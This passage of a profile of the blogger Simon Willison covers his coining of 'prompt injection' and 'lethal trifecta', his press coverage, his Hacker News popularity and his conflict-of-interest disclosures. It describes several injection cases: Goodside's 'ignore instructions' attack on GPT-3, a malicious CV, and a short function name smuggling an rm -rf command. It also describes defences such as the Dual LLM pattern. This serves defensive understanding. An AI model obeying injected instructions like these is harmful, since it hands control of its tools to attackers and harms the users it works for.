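Both Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose "slop" as their 2025 word of the year. It is hard to judge how much Willison contributed to the word's popularity, because Google had also started putting AI-written answers above its US search results in May 2024. Those answers, one of which suggested adding glue to pizza, gave newspapers a reason to write about slop, and Willison gave them a short definition and someone to quote.

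### "Prompt injection" and "the lethal trifecta"

Willison has a stronger claim to the term "prompt injection". On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when told to translate a text into French, would follow instructions in the text to ignore that request and write "Haha pwned!!" instead. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that this was a security flaw and proposed "prompt injection" as the obvious name, modelled on SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Both attacks work because a program joins its own instructions to a stranger's text, which can contain commands.

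The name "prompt injection" caught on quickly. On 16 September Hackaday (2022) described "what he's calling prompt injection attacks". The same day Willison (2022) linked to an Ars Technica article about pranksters who had hijacked a Twitter bot for remote jobs. The article quoted him and used the term in its headline.

Willison's conference biography says that he coined the term "prompt injection". The Economist wrote that "Mr Willison and others independently coined the term" in the summer of 2022. The passage does not identify the others, and Willison (2025) did not dispute the wording when he reproduced it on his link blog. His original post proves that he had proposed the name by 12 September 2022, but not that he was the first to think of it. Anyone who knew about SQL injection could have made the same comparison, and Willison himself had called the name obvious. In *My Lethal Trifecta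 talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025), he stresses that he did not discover the attack. He calls coining and promoting terms one of his "weirder hobbies" and himself "a total opportunist".

Willison also thinks the name "prompt injection" partly failed. People who had never heard of SQL injection assumed it meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is a different problem called jailbreaking. He found that readers guess the meaning of a new term instead of looking it up, so he chose "lethal trifecta" because nobody can guess what it means. Readers have to ask what the three things are, and he hoped they would search for his explanation.

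The Economist used the phrase in the subtitle of *Why AI systems might never be secure* in September 2025. Its author was Alex Hern, who had co-written the Guardian's slop article and was now the magazine's AI writer. Hern interviewed Willison, who worried that people might not take the danger seriously until someone used it to steal millions of dollars. Willison called the article the clearest explanation of the problem he had seen in a mainstream publication. A user of the Straight Dope forum copied its definition, with all three parts, into a thread called *Can AI Ever Be Secure?*

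A few days later, The Economist published a second article using Willison's term, *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*, which he liked much less. It compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who could not trust their iron and so built bridges stronger than they needed to be. Willison objected that a safety margin does not work against an attacker, who will keep trying until they find the 1% of attempts that succeed. He wrote that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the trifecta's three parts, a remedy the article did not adopt.

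By the time of Moltbook, the term was circulating without Willison's help. Ma took it from Palo Alto Networks, which had credited him and added a fourth danger, that an assistant with long-term memory could store harmless-looking fragments of an attack and combine them later.

### What his press list shows

Willison uses the tag "press-quotes" for blog posts about times he was quoted in the press. By June 2026 it had 23 posts, 20 of them from 2023 or later. Of those 20, six are about articles in Ars Technica, four about articles in the Washington Post, and four about articles in the New York Times or its magazine. The Guardian, the Associated Press, MIT Technology Review, the Financial Times and The Economist appear once each. He does not name the outlet for the remaining article, which was about a privacy bug in Google's Bard.

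Ars Technica published four of the six articles from 2023, two of the six from 2024 and none of the six from 2025. General newspapers and magazines became more prominent, but the list exaggerates the change because it omits the Ars Technica article on Grok. It also omits Ma's article and the Platformer piece. For nearly all the listed articles, a reporter had spoken to Willison or obtained a comment from him, so the list is a poor measure of how often journalists use the blog itself.

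Only five of the 20 articles clearly pick up a post or a term from the blog: one each on Moltbook, Grok and the lethal trifecta, and two on slop. In most of the others, Willison comments on somebody else's news. When Washington Post reporters analysed what people ask chatbots, for example, he told them he had never seen a technology with so many uses. An MIT Technology Review article on running LLMs at home opens with his plan to keep a few on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses.

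Reporters sometimes wanted Willison's judgement. In January 2024 Kyle Orland of Ars Technica investigated a comedy special that an AI had supposedly written in the style of the late George Carlin. Willison thought a person had probably written it, because its structure was beyond anything he had seen from GPT-4. A spokesperson for the podcast behind the special then confirmed to the New York Times that one of the hosts had written the whole special.

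Journalists have not settled on how to describe him. The examples below come from his list.

| Outlet | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | November 2023 | "AI researcher" |
| Washington Post | August 2024 | "a programmer and independent researcher" |
| Washington Post | January 2025 | "a software developer who has tested many AI tools" |
| New York Times | May 2025 | "an A.I. fan who is a longtime programmer and blogger" |
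| Associated Press | July 2025 | "an independent AI researcher" |
| Financial Times | August 2025 | "programmer" |
| New York Times Magazine | March 2026 | "a tech entrepreneur and an influential blogger" |

In covering the Grok story, The Decoder also called him a "computer scientist". "Researcher" can suggest someone who trains models or studies their inner workings, whereas Willison mostly tests finished products and builds software with them. "A.I. fan", used by the Times, is the least flattering description on the list, but it made his criticism harder to dismiss. The article was about Amazon programmers who disliked being pushed to use AI, and Willison explained why checking a machine's code is less fun than writing your own.

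The Washington Post ended its January 2025 article on AI agents with a quotation from Willison. He said that their potential was amazing if you ignored safety, security and privacy, and that he did not see how to get past those problems. He wrote afterwards that he was not sure his sceptical tone came across in print.

None of the articles he lists attacks him, but this is weak evidence of his reputation among journalists. He chooses what to include, and an article that criticised him without quoting him would not belong on the list.

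## Why engineers read it, and whether it is independent

Programmers vote on what they read at Hacker News, so the blog's standing with them is easier to measure than its standing with journalists. Michael Lynch, a blogger and longtime user of the site, adds up those votes for thousands of personal blogs. In Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025*, he ranked Willison first for the third year running. Lynch thought that year's obsession with AI didn't fully explain the result, because plenty of people blog about AI and he believed only Willison was popular on the site. His first explanation was that Willison "isn't selling you anything".

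### How the ranking works

Lynch decides by hand which sites are personal blogs. As he explains in *About*, a single person must write the site, and social media accounts and pages on github.com don't count. He then adds up the points of every submission that scored at least 20. If people submit the same page twice and both submissions reach 20, he counts both.

Ranking blogs by total points favours people who publish a lot. Fifty posts with 100 points each beat four posts with 1,000 each. In a Hacker News thread started by sharjeelsayed, *The highest-ranking personal blogs of Hacker News*, Lynch said he had wanted to rank blogs by average score as well, but thought that would be unfair to authors like Willison, who has many high-scoring posts and many that score little or nothing. He was almost sure that Paul Graham, who created Hacker News, would have the highest average.

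Readers in the same thread pointed out some mistakes in the sorting. Lynch had left out Ken Shirriff's blog because he assumed that its address, righto.com, was too valuable to belong to a personal site. After he restored it, Shirriff ranked eighth of all time.

One user in the thread called Willison an "unapologetic" self-promoter but saw nothing wrong with that. Willison does submit his own work. He submitted *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026) under his username, simonw, and it got 1,094 points and 1,245 comments. But a post's success still depends on other people's votes.

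Willison reports in *The most popular blogs of Hacker News in 2025* that he ranked 85th in Lynch's data for 2007, 30th for 2021 and third for 2022, and that he is third of all time, behind Graham and the cybercrime reporter Brian Krebs. The 2022 ranking came before LLMs were his main subject, so they are probably not the whole reason for his popularity. He expects many blogs from 2007 to be missing from the list.

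### Brenda and the IBM slide

Willison published more than 1,000 posts in 2025, of which Lynch counted only 118 as full-length articles. Some of the most popular posts were a few lines long. Lynch points out that Willison often finds ideas on TikTok or Twitter and moves them to the open web, where Hacker News users can discuss them more easily.

On 5 November 2025, Willison (2025) posted a quotation from a TikTok video about Microsoft adding its AI assistant, Copilot, to Excel. The speaker calls Excel "the beast that drives our entire economy" and credits Brenda, a mid-level employee in every finance department, with having tamed it. When Brenda's boss wants a change to her report, he asks the AI instead of sending the report back to her, and the AI gets it badly wrong.

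isaacfrond, not Willison, submitted *I'm worried that they put co-pilot in Excel*, which had 379 points and 289 comments after 15 hours and 494 points three months later. One commenter, AkshatM, noticed that people defend automation by saying that Brenda makes mistakes and machines don't, then reject AI by saying the opposite. He thought both arguments could be right, because people trust a machine when the job is tedious and well understood and they can see that the machine works reliably. Another commenter predicted that an AI mistake would one day bankrupt a listed company.

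The quotation takes less than a minute to read, and anyone who has worked in an office can picture Brenda, so people could join in without knowing how an LLM works. The joke was someone else's, and Willison's contribution was to notice the video and transcribe the right part. His blog still gets all the points in Lynch's ranking.

He did more work on another popular short post. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reproduced a slide from a 1979 IBM training course, which states that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Werdmuller (2024) had posted the slide eight months earlier under the same title, with a link to Willison's question on Twitter about where it came from. Willison's post collected the answers. The earliest copy he knew of was a tweet from 2017, the owner said a flood had destroyed the original,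 and an IBM archivist had searched several times without finding another.

The slide's date therefore depends on one Twitter user's account. In a response titled *a computer can never be* (2025), a reader writes that Willison "tracked it down to a training manual from 1979", which overstates what he found. The reader also asks whether people might make an AI system look accountable to avoid being held accountable themselves.

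### How researchers and other bloggers use it

Security researchers have used Willison's posts as sources. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cites three of them. One is his 2022 post on prompt injection, cited for the attack and, along with a tweet by Riley Goodside, for the attack's name. Another, "Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection", is cited in a list of proposed defences, which is odd given its title.

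The third matters most to the paper. In April 2023 Willison proposed a design he called the Dual LLM pattern, for assistants that have to read text from strangers. It works as follows:

1. A "privileged" LLM takes the user's request and plans what to do. It can use tools, such as sending email, but never reads the stranger's text.
2. When the text needs reading, the privileged LLM calls a "quarantined" LLM, which has no tools. This second model might be asked to find an email address in a document.
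3. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged LLM only the label.
4. The privileged LLM asks to send an email to VAR1, and the software fills in the real address as it sends the message.

An instruction hidden in the document never reaches the model that can act on it, but it can still corrupt the answer. In the paper's example of an assistant that screens job applications, a malicious CV could trick the quarantined LLM into reporting many years of experience, but could not make the assistant email the other CVs to an attacker.

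Beurer-Kellner and colleagues adopt the design as one of their six patterns and apply it in five of their ten case studies. They describe another pattern as a simple version of it and a third, which Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses, as the same idea taken to its limit. They do not think any of the patterns can protect a general-purpose agent, so they advise building agents that can do only certain jobs.

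Willison (2025) reviewed the paper under the same title on 13 June. He covered each pattern in a paragraph or two and pointed out that the paper cited him, so readers knew he had a reason to like it. He also described the danger more bluntly than the paper does, saying that once an LLM has read an attacker's text, readers should assume the attacker controls everything it does next, including its use of tools. He admitted he was "slightly confused" by one pattern, which removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply.

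The paper suggests that a coding agent could read outside documentation safely if a quarantined LLM first reduced it to a strict list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. Willison's most useful addition was to object that an attacker might fit an instruction into a name that short. His example, `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, has 29 characters without the brackets and refers to `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files. He had not tested it on a model. His review also has a small error, since it gives the paper 11 authors and then lists 14.

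Later that day, Willison wrote that he would like to see more informal reviews like this, because hundreds of papers come out every day and it helps when someone you respect says one is worth your time. At least one developer found the paper through Willison, according to their post *Prompt injection attacks*.

Other bloggers have taken up his rules for link posts. The developer Xuanwo started a link blog after reading them, and explained why in *My approach to running a link blog from Simon Willison*. Xuanwo had often held back from writing because an idea did not seem original enough, and liked Willison's argument that writing regularly is worthwhile anyway. In *Simon Willison*, Kinlan, who leads Google's work with developers on the Chrome browser, also agreed with the rules, especially naming the people behind a page. He had struggled on his first link blog to add anything to what he linked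 to.

In *Simon Willison's Approach to Running a Link Blog*, Gruber (2025) found that he already followed every rule he quoted from Willison. He then read that Willison's biggest influence was Gruber's site, Daring Fireball.

### What AI companies give him

Lynch wrote that Willison "isn't selling you anything", meaning that Willison writes as a heavy user of AI tools with no allegiance to any company that makes them. He compared reading Willison to getting restaurant tips from someone who dines out constantly, rather than from the owner of 20 chains. Willison did have things to sell at the time, including his monthly digest, consulting and training, but not an LLM.

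Readers can check some of this in the list of disclosures that Willison (2025) added to his blog on 23 June 2025. He called his credibility one of his most valuable assets and said he got the idea for the list from the writer Molly White. He writes that nobody pays him to write about particular topics, but that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini team and Mistral often let him try products before release. He says this often comes with free model credits and invitations to events, and that in return he often has to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time.

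He also mentions such benefits in individual posts. The table shows four from Willison's *6 posts tagged "disclosures"*, all from 2025.

| Company | What he received | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Flight, hotel and some dinners for an event in Seattle | GitHub's new coding agent was "competent" but could not accept pasted images |
| Nvidia | A preview unit of a desktop AI computer | "Great hardware, early days for the ecosystem" |
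| Anthropic | A weekend's early access to Claude Code for web | "Very promising results" |
| Microsoft | A free ticket to a GitHub conference | An article on reprogramming the conference badge |

Willison told readers they could consider the Nvidia review his "first ever sponsored post". Nvidia paid him no money and had no say over the text, but it provided hardware for the review. He says he receives no compensation for writing about specific topics, which is true of money, but the hardware could arguably count as compensation because it had value.

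Early access may matter more to him than a hotel room. He likes to publish on the day a model comes out, and he could not do that as well if a company stopped inviting him. That gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, whether or not he acts on it. The posts in the table at least show him criticizing products after accepting a benefit.

### The GPT-5 review

Willison says OpenAI is the only LLM company that has paid him. In July 2025 it invited five developers to its headquarters, gave them early access to GPT-5 and paid them to try it for a couple of hours in front of a film crew. He says OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote, apart from the embargo.

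Willison's review, *GPT-5* (2025), came out on launch day, 7 August. In the first sentence, he says that he had used the model for two weeks before release, and links to the video and his disclosures. It does not mention the payment. To learn that his time was paid, a reader would have had to follow the link or see the note he posted about an hour and a half later. The newsletter version, also called *GPT-5* (2025), mentions the early access and the video in its opening line but does not link to the disclosures there.

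In his warm review of GPT-5, Willison called it his "new favorite model". He said that it rarely made mistakes and that he had never wanted to retry a prompt on a competitor's model. He thought the prices were "aggressively competitive" and supported this with a table of 20 models. But he also wrote twice that GPT-5 was not a dramatic advance on earlier LLMs. When he asked it to sort the price table, it put two models in the wrong order.

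He was harder on OpenAI's safety report, calling its section on prompt injection "pretty weak sauce". He reproduced the report's chart of how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had up to ten tries. GPT-5's reasoning model had the best result, but 56.8% of the attacks still succeeded. Willison told developers not to assume that better models had solved the problem.

He misread part of that chart in OpenAI's favour. He wrote that Claude 3.7 scored in the 60s and that every other competing model scored at least 70%. But OpenAI's o3 scored 62.7%, so GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor by only about six points.

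Readers objected to another of Willison's claims, that he had not seen GPT-5 invent a single fact. He added an update agreeing that this was partly because, after years of practice, he avoided the kinds of question that make LLMs invent things. The update shows how an honest expert can give beginners too good an impression of a model.

Other launch-day coverage was less enthusiastic. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reported that some charts in OpenAI's presentation made no sense, including one in which a 47.4% bar was taller than a 50% bar. Google overtook OpenAI in the prediction markets as the favourite to have the best model at the end of August. Platformer also argued that launch day is the worst time to review a model. Willison's two weeks of early access partly answer that objection, though he could not see how the public would react. By the next day he was reading complaints on Reddit,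 and his *Series* page on GPT-5 lists a post from 8 August about OpenAI's surprise removal of the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Sponsors and a day a week at an AI lab

Lynch published his explanation just after the end of 2025, before Willison (2026) announced on 19 February 2026 that he had started to sell weekly sponsorship. Willison had long resisted sponsorship because he feared damaging his reputation as an independent voice. He changed his mind after seeing how the security blogger Troy Hunt did it, with one line of text at the top of the page and no tracking. Willison's sponsors get a similar line on his blog and a message at the top of his newsletter. He said the money helped make up for not taking a full-time job, and promised not to write anything in exchange for it.

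The first sponsor was Teleport, which advertised a way to "secure, govern, and operate AI". In September, Willison's newsletter carried a message from Greptile, whose AI agents review programmers' code. Neither company makes the models he reviews, but both benefit when more programmers use AI, and many of his posts encourage them to.

Microsoft's sponsorship is harder to judge. In May 2026 its online store for apps and AI agents sponsored the newsletter in which Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had found "product-market fit", meaning a product that enough customers would pay for. There is no sign that the sponsor influenced the essay. But Microsoft also sells access to LLMs through GitHub Copilot, and in November 2026 Willison still stated in his disclosures that he had not accepted payments from LLM vendors, except for the GPT-5 session. That statement is correct only if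 Microsoft does not count as an LLM vendor.

Willison also discloses that he works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an AI research lab run by the programmer Jesse Vincent. The lab makes superpowers, a set of reusable instructions for coding agents. This is the closest he comes to a conflict of interest, because he has a regular job with a company whose product belongs to the field he covers most. He does not name his consulting clients. He says he will disclose any conflict in the post it affects, but readers have to trust him to recognise one.

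Willison was enthusiastic about AI coding before the sponsorship. On 11 January 2026, five weeks before he announced the sponsorship, Willison (2026) linked to an essay by a programmer who felt "great" about having written code that LLMs were trained on, and who expected the models to help small teams compete with big companies. Willison wrote that he liked this "hopeful positive outlook".
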